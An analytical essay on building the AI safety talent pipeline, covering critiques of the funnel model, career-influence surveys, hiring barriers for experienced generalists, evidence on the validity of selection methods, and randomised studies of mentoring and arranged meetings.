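People in effective altruism argued about the funnel well before AI safety programmes grew to their present size, mostly objecting to which people it counts. Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021) argued that the Centre for Effective Altruism's version defines people by what they contribute to the movement, and so emphasises people joining more than what they do in the world. They also objected that it shows a straight path to the core, which organisers may take to be the best path for everybody.

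They thought the funnel model left out three groups. The first is people who use the movement's ideas without taking part in its activities. The second is people who take part for years without moving toward the core, perhaps because they need time before making a large change. The third is people who leave, temporarily or for good, and nobody learns why because those who stay are easier to measure.

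Agarwalla and Khandelwal still considered the funnel suitable for an organisation that is hiring, for a group that wants more active members, and for people who follow similar, direct routes. For the community as a whole, they proposed a model centred on the individual, with five phases: discovering the ideas, learning about them, exploring them more seriously, making a major life change, and staying committed for more than five years. People can follow different paths through these phases.

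The model came from about 22 in-depth interviews that Agarwalla and Benjamin Skubi held between July and September 2019, with follow-ups in February 2020. Five of the journeys show how poorly a single sequence fits:

- Andy heard about effective giving from a colleague, moved from consulting to a technology company while his partner finished her studies, and planned to apply for jobs in the movement later.
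- Bob organised a student group, and then spent months applying both to effective altruist organisations and for well-paid jobs related to his doctorate.
- Carla worked as a technical AI researcher, found it a poor fit, felt guilty about that, and turned to therapy work.
- Daniel hardly took part in the community and skipped the exploration phase. He trained as a nurse practitioner so that he could give away half his income.
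- Edward knew about the ideas for years before he became seriously involved in 2018. He then wanted to move from software engineering to AI alignment, but a chronic injury held him up.

A funnel for AI safety would record Carla as a loss and might never record Daniel, although he had made one of the largest commitments of the five. These cases are good evidence that the funnel misses people whom the movement influenced. They are weaker evidence of how many it misses, because all of the interviewees were considering a career change or already making one, so people with steady careers had little chance of appearing in the sample. Agarwalla and Khandelwal also found it hard to identify common stages and describe their mapping as very preliminary.

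They acknowledged that the individual model ignores how much more some people contribute than others, is complicated enough to make decisions harder, and doesn't tell an organiser whom to help first. Those are serious faults for a funder with fifty places to allocate, but they matter less to an adviser, who can ask Edward what is stopping him. A conversion rate would show only that he hasn't moved. A transition table could include Daniel and Carla, but it wouldn't record Carla's guilt or Edward's injury.

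Nash (2019) suggested in *Community vs network* that about 90% of people who know about effective altruism belong to a loose network, and only 10% to the community that attends events or contributes to online discussions. Many people in the network are busy, have 10 to 20 years' experience, and may want advice on a donation or a career change once every few years. Nash thought organisers should give them one to three useful contacts instead of trying to get them to more events, and should create more groups around professions and fewer around cities.

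His argument relied on a rough assumption that the average person has the same impact in either group. If members of the community have m times as much impact on average, their share of the total is

10m / (10m + 90)

With m = 1 the community has 10% of the impact, and with m = 3 it has 25%. Nash was therefore right that doubling or tripling the average would leave most of the impact in the network. The two groups have equal impact at m = 9. But commenters on *Community vs network* pointed out that people in effective altruism often believe some members have 100 or 1,000 times the impact of others. At m = 100, the community would have about 92% of the impact.

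Nash replied that the network probably has its own exceptional people, such as senior civil servants, and that they might be just as common there. A commenter answered that even a slight difference in how common they are would make the groups' averages very different, and nobody could be sure which would be higher. That objection seems right, because when a few people account for most of the impact, a group's size is a poor guide to its importance. The 90% figure is also uncertain. Nash put the community at 500 to 2,000 people, while a commenter with a broader definition estimated about 13,000.

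His advice can still hold without the percentages. A new contact for an experienced outsider may be worthwhile because it takes little effort, and it may bring news to people who would otherwise never hear it. Both critiques are about effective altruism, though, which has donors, student groups and many causes. AI safety is narrower and a job is more often the goal, so the funnel may fit it somewhat better.

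### The funder's survey

Another objection to field-building is that if people choose careers randomly and chaotically, perhaps nobody can influence their choices. This objection doesn't depend on forecasting. Bergal raises it herself and answers it with two surveys and a set of career stories.

The objection is mistaken because careers can be hard to predict without being hard to influence. Suppose a retreat raises each of the 150 course-takers' yearly chance of a job from 3% to 4%. Expected hires over five years would rise from 21 to about 28, though nobody could tell which people the retreat had helped. The only way to find out whether programmes do influence careers is to measure their effects.

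Coefficient Giving surveyed people about their influences in 2020 and again in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 329 people named, in their own words, the four influences most important to their current career path, and 60% of them named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only 2% named MATS, but the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

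A quarter of the 329 people surveyed named the same kind of group, which is some evidence that organised activities matter. If careers were shaped entirely by private accidents, we would expect few answers to recur. Four features of the survey limit what else we can conclude from it.

Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were already doing work it considered important on global catastrophic risks in general, or who seemed likely to, including some promising people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours describes them as several hundred people in the field and leaves out the caveats, which makes the result sound firmer than it is. Bergal writes that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. Such organisations are more likely to know the people they have helped.

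Three surveys that asked about 80,000 Hours suggest that the choice of respondents can greatly change the answer. 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, while Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* drew on the wider effective altruism community.

| Survey | What people named | Share naming 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, own users | The effective altruism resource that most influenced their career | 61% |
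| Rethink Priorities, wider community | The things with the largest effect on their ability to do good | 37% (website only) |
| Coefficient Giving, 329 people it selected | Their four most important influences of any kind | 20% |

Both the questions and the people differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from each. In the Rethink Priorities survey, personal contacts, at 39%, came slightly ahead of the 80,000 Hours website.

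Recall is another difficulty, because people were explaining choices they had made years earlier, and someone who is happy with her career may give too much credit to whatever came before it. Rose's report on the 2020 survey suggests that such memories are unstable. When respondents named influences freely, local and student groups came first or joint first, but when they chose from a list, the groups dropped to fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. In a sample of 50 replies, about a fifth of the people named an organisation, a piece of writing or a discussion group among their top factors, but later chose something they hadn't named instead.

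The funder also had an interest in the result. Bergal wrote her post to encourage more people to do the kind of work her team pays for. Respondents knew who was asking, and Bergal accepts that this may have made them think of funded programmes. Some may also have hoped for a grant. Her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the 60% is the uncorrected figure. That figure also depends partly on how much the team funds. If Coefficient Giving had supported twice as many of the organisations on the list, the percentage would have risen even if nobody's career had changed.

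The lack of a comparison group is the hardest problem to fix afterwards. If 1,000 people join a student group, 1,000 similar people don't, and 100 from each set end up in AI safety, then the group has made no difference. Yet half of the 200 people in the field were members, and many of them will sincerely say that the group led them there. To measure the group's effect, a researcher would need to know how many of the people who went elsewhere had also been members.

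Even with a comparison group, small effects are hard to detect. In the retreat example, two groups of 150 would often differ by about as much as 21 and 28 hires through chance alone. A study would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Programmes with many more suitable applicants than places could at least follow both the applicants they accept and those they narrowly reject, though the two groups would still differ slightly from the start.

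Finally, a program can influence a career without improving it. A commenter on the *EA meta funding landscape report* accepts that 80,000 Hours has had a tremendous influence, but thinks it draws people away from valuable work on other causes and has led some into building more capable AI. Someone who agrees could accept the 60% figure and still count some of that influence as harm.

### What the career stories describe

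Bergal also published accounts of how nine people came to the field. These can easily be read as success stories for organised programmes, and almost as easily as evidence for planned happenstance.

| Person | Organised part | Unplanned part |
|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau, grantmaker | A small workshop in 2022 | At the workshop he met someone who offered him a teaching post at a machine learning boot camp |
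| Adam Kaufman, researcher | A Harvard reading group, a retreat and MATS | At the retreat, he talked in a hot tub to the head of the organisation that now employs him |
| Rachel Weinberg, conference founder | A university group and the same 2022 workshop | Someone she met there took on a troubled conference at the last minute, and Weinberg helped to run it |
| Aric Floyd, video presenter | An AI risk workshop and a teaching job at a fellowship | A colleague from the teaching job later brought him into a video project |
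| Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research | A grant and MATS | In his first week at university, somebody handed him a book about superintelligent AI |

In several of these stories, the chance event happened at the programme itself. Nadeau says it was "extremely random" that he went to the workshop. He expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed six weeks, and the boot camp led to an internship and later a job. This was luck for him, but organisers intend a workshop that brings students together with people in the field to lead to such offers, even if nobody could have predicted who would make one to whom. His meeting there still fits the definition of a chance event, much like the statistician's conversation over coffee.

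This helps to explain why the two camps disagree about the same careers. If two of the 25 people at a retreat get jobs, the organiser can correctly describe a conversion rate of 8%, and each of the two can correctly describe a conversation that might easily not have happened.

The stories fit the order of the funnel less well. Hobbhahn's comes closest. He read about the problem, studied machine learning, did research on a grant, went to MATS and founded an organisation. Nadeau taught at a boot camp before he had a job in the field. Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided against research, worked in web development and then came back to start a conference. Ryan Kidd took part in MATS, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it, and now runs it. A funnel can't represent Weinberg's return, which a transition table would record like any other move.

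Encouragement also comes up often, and it is hard to classify as either chance or the effect of a programme. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, says that older students at Harvard kept reminding him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, already knew some of the people an 80,000 Hours adviser put him in touch with, but he hadn't had the initiative to contact them before the call gave him a reason to.

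The nine people differ in how much they think these influences changed their careers. Hobbhahn says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks that friends at Oxford may have sped her up by about six months, though they also led her to a summer fellowship. A planner who counts each case as one career gained would badly overstate the effect of Brewer's friends. If an influence only brings someone into the field six months sooner, it adds six months of work, or perhaps a fortieth of a twenty-year career.

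Bergal says that she partly cherry-picked the stories and that she used Claude, an AI model, to write the summaries accompanying the quotations for all but Nanda's. Nadeau and Brewer work for the funder, while Kidd and Floyd work for organisations it supports. More importantly, all nine ended up in the field. Two of the stories feature the same small workshop series, and two others feature the AI risk workshop that Floyd attended. The guest lists presumably still exist, so Coefficient Giving could trace everyone on them and find out how many had similar conversations there but returned to their previous work.

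## Recruiting people who did not come through the stages

Many of the people in Bergal's stories found AI safety through a student group, a workshop or a fellowship. Ana, the bank's security engineer, would more likely first encounter it by applying for a job. She would be experienced, but some of the other applicants would already know the field's vocabulary and staff.

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* describes the difficulties of moving into AI safety and was written by two professionals who were trying to do so themselves. Generalists here are people who run operations, build organisations or manage research. In 2026 the pair interviewed 25 other people: 18 experienced professionals making serious efforts to join the field, and 7 organisation leaders or talent specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in areas such as law, government, technology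 and healthcare. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

Most of the 18 interviewees contacted the interviewers through the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in. Anyone who had found it easy had less reason to respond. The interviews are good evidence that certain barriers exist, but they can't show how many applicants run into them.

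### How organisations hire now

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Accounts of how long employers spend on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At those rates, reading 670 applications would take between about 6 and 56 hours.

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another applicant spent weeks on forms and tests, then found at the final interview that the interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. Some forms that were supposed to take half an hour contained several essay questions.

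Employers also look for signs of commitment. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes she had joined and whether she used the right terms. A security engineer at a bank could care a great deal about AI risk and show none of these signs. One recruiter had been asked to look for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition.

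Organisations and candidates from other fields both struggle to tell which qualifications matter. Three organisations said they had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their own were relevant. Someone with ten years in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. A public health specialist who commented on the interviews had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, but her own government work had mostly involved making quick decisions with too little information.

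Employers have reasons to distrust written applications. AI systems make it easy to produce a polished one, and some candidates now send CVs that match the job description too closely to be credible. One recruiter telephoned applicants and found that some couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

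### Two separate complaints

Critics of this system often say that AI safety organisations both need people from other fields and wrongly reject them. Either claim could be true without the other.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, so they wanted new staff who could work almost alone. Governance organisations most lacked people who knew from experience how government works, which nobody can learn from reading alone. AI companies needed senior software engineers to build safety methods into products, a skill that usually takes years in industry to develop. Several organisations also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of the routine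 work.

These interviews support hiring experienced people more clearly than hiring outsiders. A laboratory short of senior researchers needs someone who has already done research, so hiring a lawyer with twenty years' practice wouldn't help. AI companies mostly fill their engineering posts from their own staff. The need for outsiders looks clearest in policy, but MATS Research spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work and describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions.

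Training programmes are poorly suited to supplying people for roles outside research. In 2025 a graduate of a selective pre-university fellowship counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and found only three for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. The graduate argued that this wastes talent, because someone who just misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy, and organisations end up with managers who were chosen for research and are using their second-best skill.

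It is less clear that experienced people are scarce. The head of a career bootcamp, commenting on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, was surprised to read of a shortage because the bootcamp already attracted many accomplished professionals interested in AI safety. If that is typical, experienced candidates exist, but employers either can't find them or don't want them.

The second claim, about wrongful rejection, is harder to establish. One hiring manager said that each round usually produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready to advance. With one post to fill, even a perfect process would reject at least 19 of them. Similarly, a commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* notes that when a post attracts 300 to 500 applicants, an employer can hire the best one and still reject many who are about as capable. Those rejections are a loss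 to the candidates, and perhaps to the world, but they don't show that the employer chose badly.

To show that, a critic would need evidence that some rejected candidates would have done better than the person hired, and nobody seems to have collected it. The strongest hint is that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants and still stay empty for months, but this could also mean that none of the applicants was suitable.

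### Why employers are cautious

A poor hire can harm a small research organisation beyond the money spent on salary. MATS Research found that each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision falls, so a new colleague who needs constant help leaves less for others. This is why employers rely heavily on references from people they trust. They learn little from a professor's praise, since professors praise most of their students. They learn more from an established AI safety researcher who has worked with the candidate and can compare her with others in the field.

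A simple calculation shows how fear of a bad hire affects the decision. Suppose that over a year a good hire adds 100 units of value, a bad one destroys 300, and an empty post costs nothing. If a candidate has a probability p of being good, hiring her is worthwhile when

100p > 300(1 − p)

which means p must exceed 75%. An employer with these costs is right to reject someone with a 70% chance of doing well. If leaving the post empty itself does 50 units of harm, the threshold falls to 62.5%. Seven of the experienced applicants questioned the employers' caution, and some contrasted it with the field's willingness to take risks when it makes grants. The two interviewers themselves argue that a field that may have little time should count the cost of every vacant month. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance said that employers there treat bad hires as a normal cost and worry more about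 empty posts.

Employers also care about context, meaning knowledge of the field's problems, arguments and ways of working. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* suggests that some skilled applicants fail late in the hiring process because they lack this knowledge or don't show it, though it also partly blames the community.

The critic of research fellowships compared two candidates for a senior management job, one who had come up through MATS and research management and one with an MBA and a career managing people at a technology company. An experienced hiring manager replied that, if forced to choose on that information alone, they would take the researcher, because the researcher could learn to manage people adequately but the manager could not learn enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, and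 described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at one organisation until all of them dropped out. The critic replied that the hiring manager had persuaded them.

This is a good argument about jobs that involve judging research. It doesn't apply to a head of finance, and applies only partly to a head of security. In the first round of interviews, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. They disagreed about research managers. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions and was delighted with the hire, but one success is weak evidence of how often such hires work.

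### What the career theories imply for recruiting

If the theories are right about how irregular careers are, an organisation should make it possible for people to join by unexpected routes. This suggests six changes.

| Design | Theory behind it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe posts in ordinary professional terms | Boundaryless careers | People seldom consider a move until they believe their skills will transfer |
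| Let people enter at any level | Boundaryless careers and the braided river | People change employer and field at every age |
| Test the work itself | Boundaryless careers ("knowing how") | Skills can carry over when credentials don't |
| Teach context after hiring | Happenstance learning theory | People learn much of what they need from work they are already doing |
| Offer short paid trials | Chaos theory of careers | A small experiment limits the cost of a wrong forecast |
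| Advertise beyond existing contacts | Weak ties and planned happenstance | News of the job reaches people who would never have heard it by chance |

The first change takes almost no effort. Four of the experienced applicants had come across job titles and terms that don't match those used elsewhere, and five had seen posts that combined several unrelated jobs. Ana might search for "incident response" or "head of information security", but not "special projects", and if she found a post with that title, she couldn't tell whether it required her skills.

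Some people already enter AI safety at a senior level. The announcement for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an online event about routes into the field, lists a speaker who leads people operations at the research organisation FAR.AI. She joined the field without changing profession, after more than a decade of recruiting and operations work for start-ups, investors and charities. By contrast, the three-month Generator Residency, created to address the shortage of generalists, is for people early in their careers.

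One interviewee suggested the former Presidential Management Fellowship, in the American civil service, as a model for teaching context after hiring. It took graduates from any discipline and tested whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and work with others. Those who passed could take a post at any federal agency, with two paid years to find out whether it suited both sides. AI safety has many small employers instead of one large one, so they would have to agree to trust the same test before they could use this model.

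Protean career theory concerns whether people use their own values to make career decisions. Attending a conference is weak evidence that they do, so an interviewer assessing values could instead ask candidates about a time they gave up money or a promotion to do what they thought was right. Committed candidates from outside the field can answer this as well as those already in it.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* goes further and proposes recruiting without applications. It suggests that organisers seek out promising mid-career professionals and hold events like Praxis, which introduced champion debaters to AI safety. Its organisers invited talented debaters from their own networks. Inviting people directly spares them the work of applying, but it does little for anyone the organisers don't know, and staff referrals have the same drawback.

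None of these theories was developed to help employers choose staff, and someone who believes careers should be orderly could accept most of the six designs. Parsons, for example, wanted people to match their abilities to their work and would not have objected to a work test. Research on selection is needed to find out whether the designs pick better people.

### What selection research supports

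Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between how candidates score on it and how well they later do the job, usually as rated by a supervisor. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of validity estimates became the standard reference. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised its estimates, mostly downwards.

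The revision concerns a statistical correction. Employers can usually measure the later performance only of people they hired. These people vary less than the applicants did, which makes a selection method look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between the method's scores and performance upwards. The earlier summaries based the size of this adjustment on studies in which employers had used the method to choose people, but applied it to studies of existing staff, whom employers had mostly chosen in other ways. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of the studies were of existing staff, so the adjustment was often much too large.

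About nine settings in ten should have a validity above the low end in the table. The last column converts the revised average validity, r, into a chance using the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Low end | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates does the job better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
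| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the job under test conditions. Both predict job performance better than an ordinary conversation does, and the methods closest to the job tend to predict it best. This supports the third design. No single method is close to certain, so employers do better to combine several.

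*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only 0.06 between past experience and job performance, across 44 samples with 11,785 people. The paper cautions employers against selecting people on the usual measures of experience. This weakens the case for hiring more experienced professionals into AI safety, since fifteen years in a profession is a poor reason to hire someone. A lack of AI safety experience may also be a poor reason to reject someone.

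That doesn't make a novice as good a security lead as Ana. Employers seldom hire novices to lead security teams, so studies of people in these jobs mostly compare those with some experience to those with more. The kind of experience may also matter. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started a job, and that experience of specific tasks predicts how well they do in training. Both results rest on few studies. An employer would learn more by asking Ana which attacks she has dealt with than by counting her years at the bank.

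Structured interviews have the highest average but vary a great deal, from about 0.18 to 0.66. Huffcutt and Murphy welcome the high average in *Structured interviews* and draw attention to this variation. Part of it may come from what the questions measure. Hough and Oswald (2023) point out in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that an interview is a method that can assess almost any quality. An organisation could run a structured interview by asking every candidate the same ten questions about AI safety vocabulary and scoring the answers carefully, but it would learn very little about whether someone can protect its computers.

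Two of the six designs also conflict with each other. Work samples and knowledge tests suit jobs that people can already do, and Sackett and colleagues say they generally don't suit jobs where the employer teaches the skill after hiring. If an organisation plans to teach context later, it should keep context out of the test. Ana's test could ask her to handle a break-in at an unnamed company, without covering how AI models are trained. Where an employer plans long and expensive training, a general ability test may be more useful, since such tests have long predicted how well people learn. However, nobody has yet rechecked that finding using the revised corrections.

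The choice of test also affects who gets through. In American data, the average gap in scores between White and Black candidates was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews. An organisation that adopts work tests to make hiring more open should watch for this gap.

Some psychologists reject the revised figures. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argue that existing staff are also a restricted group, so the larger corrections were justified, especially for ability tests. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the best-known older correction treated applicants as about 50% more varied than the staff in each job, whereas newer data of similar size put the difference at 6%. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) maintains that the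 evidence still supports such tests. The dispute makes little difference to the case against counting years of experience, because experience also ranked last of these six methods in the 1998 figures.

Sackett and colleagues also advise employers to use the averages as a guide, not as the validity to expect in any one organisation. AI safety employers have particular reason to be careful because they often want independent judgement, which a one-hour test is unlikely to reveal. Some of those who spoke to MATS Research thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to separate truly independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. A one-hour test can show whether Ana knows what to do when someone steals a password, but not whether she will notice a neglected problem in her second year.

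### One post, two processes

Suppose Hal's organisation needs a security lead. The figures below are invented, but the staged process has the eight stages the senior professional described. Both processes use tests that already exist.

| Staged process | People | Applicant hours | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application with essays | 300 | 1,200 | 25 |
| Conversation about AI safety | 40 | 40 | 40 |
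| Two four-hour work tests | 20, then 10 | 120 | 30 |
| Three interviews with leaders | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| One-week trial | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,455 | 130 |

The open process advertises to security professionals in general and attracts twice as many people. Applicants answer a few factual questions on a form, such as whether they have led the response to a break-in.

| Open process | People | Applicant hours | Staff hours |
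|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual form | 600 | 300 | 20 |
| One-hour work test, marked without names | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Structured interview with two interviewers | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| One-week paid trial | 3 | 120 | 30 |
| Teaching context to the new hire | 1 | – | 40 |
| Total | | 535 | 145 |

The average applicant spends nearly five hours on the staged process and less than one on the open process. Staff spend slightly longer on the open process because someone has to teach the new security lead about AI safety. If a senior researcher does the teaching, the 40 hours come from the people with the least time to spare. An operations manager could do much of it instead.

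The two processes are likely to lead to different mistakes. In the staged process, the essay screen comes first. Ana's essays mention no fellowship and use none of the expected terms, so she is rejected before anyone tests her. A rival who has completed two fellowships but never dealt with a break-in passes the essay screen and the conversation but fails the work test. Later stages can catch people who were wrongly passed earlier, but they can't bring back people who were wrongly rejected. The useful test that takes the least effort to run therefore belongs as early as possible.

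The organisation may never notice that it lost Ana. Suppose that 30 of the 300 applicants could do the job well and that passing the essay screen is unrelated to ability. On average, 4 of those 30 will be among the 40 who pass. The 26 capable people who are screened out conclude that the process doesn't work, but hiring managers can truthfully say that it does, because 4 good candidates are plenty for one post.

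The open process will probably admit more people who are good at security but indifferent to the organisation's purpose. Some will leave when a bank offers more money. Others may impose a bank's rules on researchers who need to move quickly. Candidates could also have an AI system do the one-hour home test, so interviewers should ask them to explain their answers.

A paid trial helps with several of these problems. In the earlier calculation, a bad hire destroyed 300 units of value, so a candidate needed a 75% chance of success to be worth hiring. If a trial ends bad matches early enough to limit the loss to 50 units, the required chance falls to one in three, and many more outsiders meet it. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a fellowship does but would produce less research.

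A four-week trial would exclude people who can't leave their jobs, and even one week would use up much of Ana's annual leave. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) hoped for opportunities that don't require moving away for months at a time. Paid evening work on a real problem, spread over a month, would show less about how a candidate fits into the office but would let far more people take part. Selection research doesn't show how well either format works, because its figures for work samples don't come from week-long trials of this kind.

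Better tests should help an employer more than extra applicants do. If an organisation interviews 40 similar candidates and hires the top scorer, that person will on average be 2.16 × r standard deviations better at the job than the typical candidate, where r is the validity of the interview. This advantage is 0.41 standard deviations with an unstructured interview (r = 0.19) and 0.91 with a structured one (r = 0.42). Using the structured interview with 100 candidates instead of 40 raises it only to 1.05. Wider advertising matters most to people who would otherwise not have heard of the post, and to employers whose usual contacts include nobody with the right skills.

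An organisation that uses the staged process can check whether its essay screen rejects good people. It can pick 20 rejected applicants at random, pay them to take the same work test as the 20 who reached that stage, and have someone mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. In the example, this would add 20 hours of marking. If the rejected applicants do about as well as the others, the screen isn't measuring ability to do the work, though it may still measure commitment. With 20 people in each group, only a very large difference would be clear, so several organisations would need to run the check and pool their results.

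## Supporting people whose careers take irregular paths

In the open hiring process, 600 security professionals apply for one post at Hal's organisation. Suppose Ana comes second. Whether she ever works in AI safety may then depend on whom she meets, how long she can afford to keep trying, whether anyone stays in touch with her, and what advice she gets when her plan fails. Field-builders can help by arranging meetings, making small grants, staying in touch, and updating their advice as circumstances change. The best experiments on such support come from medicine and economics, where careers are more settled.

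### Arranged meetings

Arranged meetings are most useful to people who have skills but few contacts in the field, since acquaintances often hear of work that close friends don't. 80,000 Hours gives The Curve conference and FAR.AI's alignment workshops as examples of events where people make connections and start projects. It is hard to tell how much such events achieve, because the people who attend might have found collaborators anyway.

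In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by deciding at random who met whom. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 for new medical uses of imaging technology, and researchers who wanted to apply had to come to one of three evening events. The 402 participants went to breakout rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

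Two researchers in the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two researchers in different rooms. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. That is only about eight extra pairs, and the result was significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the statistical model. If the effect is real, each extra pair took about 75 hours of researchers' time, or about 600 hours in total.

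Every participant later received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, but that was apparently no substitute for meeting in person. Having a clinical area in common also helped. Of the 19 pairs from the same room, 11 worked in the same area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms.

The Harvard researchers had a strong reason to act on a good conversation, because each application needed at least two people and was due in about five weeks. Someone who meets a possible collaborator at an AI safety retreat usually goes home to other work, without a similar reason to follow up. Organisers could copy the Harvard conditions by offering a small fund, open for a month, to pairs who met at the event. Introducing Ana to people who protect AI models would probably also help more than seating her beside a random researcher. Boudreau and colleagues counted applications, not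 discoveries or jobs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the resulting work would be any good.

Meetings fail when organisers keep inviting people they already know, or when nobody in the room has work to offer. They also take time and often require travel, which may be hardest for the people with the fewest contacts.

### A two-day workshop with a mentor

The American Economic Association's CeMENT workshops were for women in junior posts at research universities. Each participant sent a paper or grant proposal in advance and joined a group of four or five women in similar research areas, with one or two senior economists as mentors. The group spent about an hour on each person's work, and the mentors also held panels on publishing, grants and promotion.

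More women applied than the workshops could take, so the organisers chose participants at random within each research area. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 applicants from the 2004 to 2014 workshops for 4 to 14 years. Many of the outcomes concern tenure, a permanent academic post.

| Outcome in autumn 2018 | Share of all 365 women | Estimated effect of the workshop |
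|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 12.6% | +9.3 points |
| Tenure at an unranked institution | 18.6% | −12.0 points |
| Tenure anywhere | 55.1% | −5.3 points (not significant) |
| Non-academic job | 23.3% | −9.5 points (significant only at the 10% level) |

These are large effects for a two-day workshop. Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before their tenure decisions, which seems to explain part of the gain at the best departments. Ginther and colleagues know of many women who kept in touch for years afterwards, so the workshop may have worked partly by starting long-term relationships.

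But the workshop did not raise participants' overall chance of getting tenure. It seems to have helped women get posts at better-known departments and stay in academia. Those departments have a limited number of posts, so some of the posts participants got might otherwise have gone to other economists. AI safety programmes face the same problem. Mentoring that helps Ana beat an equally good rival to the only security post may not benefit the field.

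The format would be easy to copy and requires less from mentors than a three-month fellowship. It would probably suit people who have finished a first fellowship or recently started a job, since the economists already had research posts and knew what their universities would judge them on. Ana has no such post, and although a mentor could tell her how good her work is, no AI safety employer has promised to make a decision about her in six years using known criteria.

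### Small grants

A small grant lets someone try a new kind of work before giving up the old one. It suits people who have an idea and enough skill to begin, but no employer willing to pay for the attempt. For example, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let Marius Hobbhahn start AI safety research alongside his doctorate. The Generator Residency, a current programme with a similar purpose, helps generalists launch a new idea within three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

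The Harvard programme also offered small grants. Besides awards of $50,000, it had prizes of $2,000 for early ideas and didn't ask for a plan to carry them out. But the researchers randomised which room people were in, not who received money, so the experiment doesn't show what the prizes achieved.

Suppose Ana gets £5,000 to spend a month testing how easily an intruder could steal an AI model. She writes a good report, but nobody in the field reads it. She has learned something about whether she likes the work, but she still has no reference or offer. A funder can reduce the chance that a report goes unread by finding someone who agrees beforehand to read it and tell her frankly how it compares with other people's work.

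Grants also tend to reach people who know the funder or have practice writing applications. A fixed amount favours people with low living costs, since £5,000 might support a student for three months but a parent with a mortgage for one month.

### Contact after a rejection

Programmes can stay in touch with people they turned down and people who left, because some of them might contribute later. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them advise applying again. Nearly half recommend BlueDot's courses, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken them.

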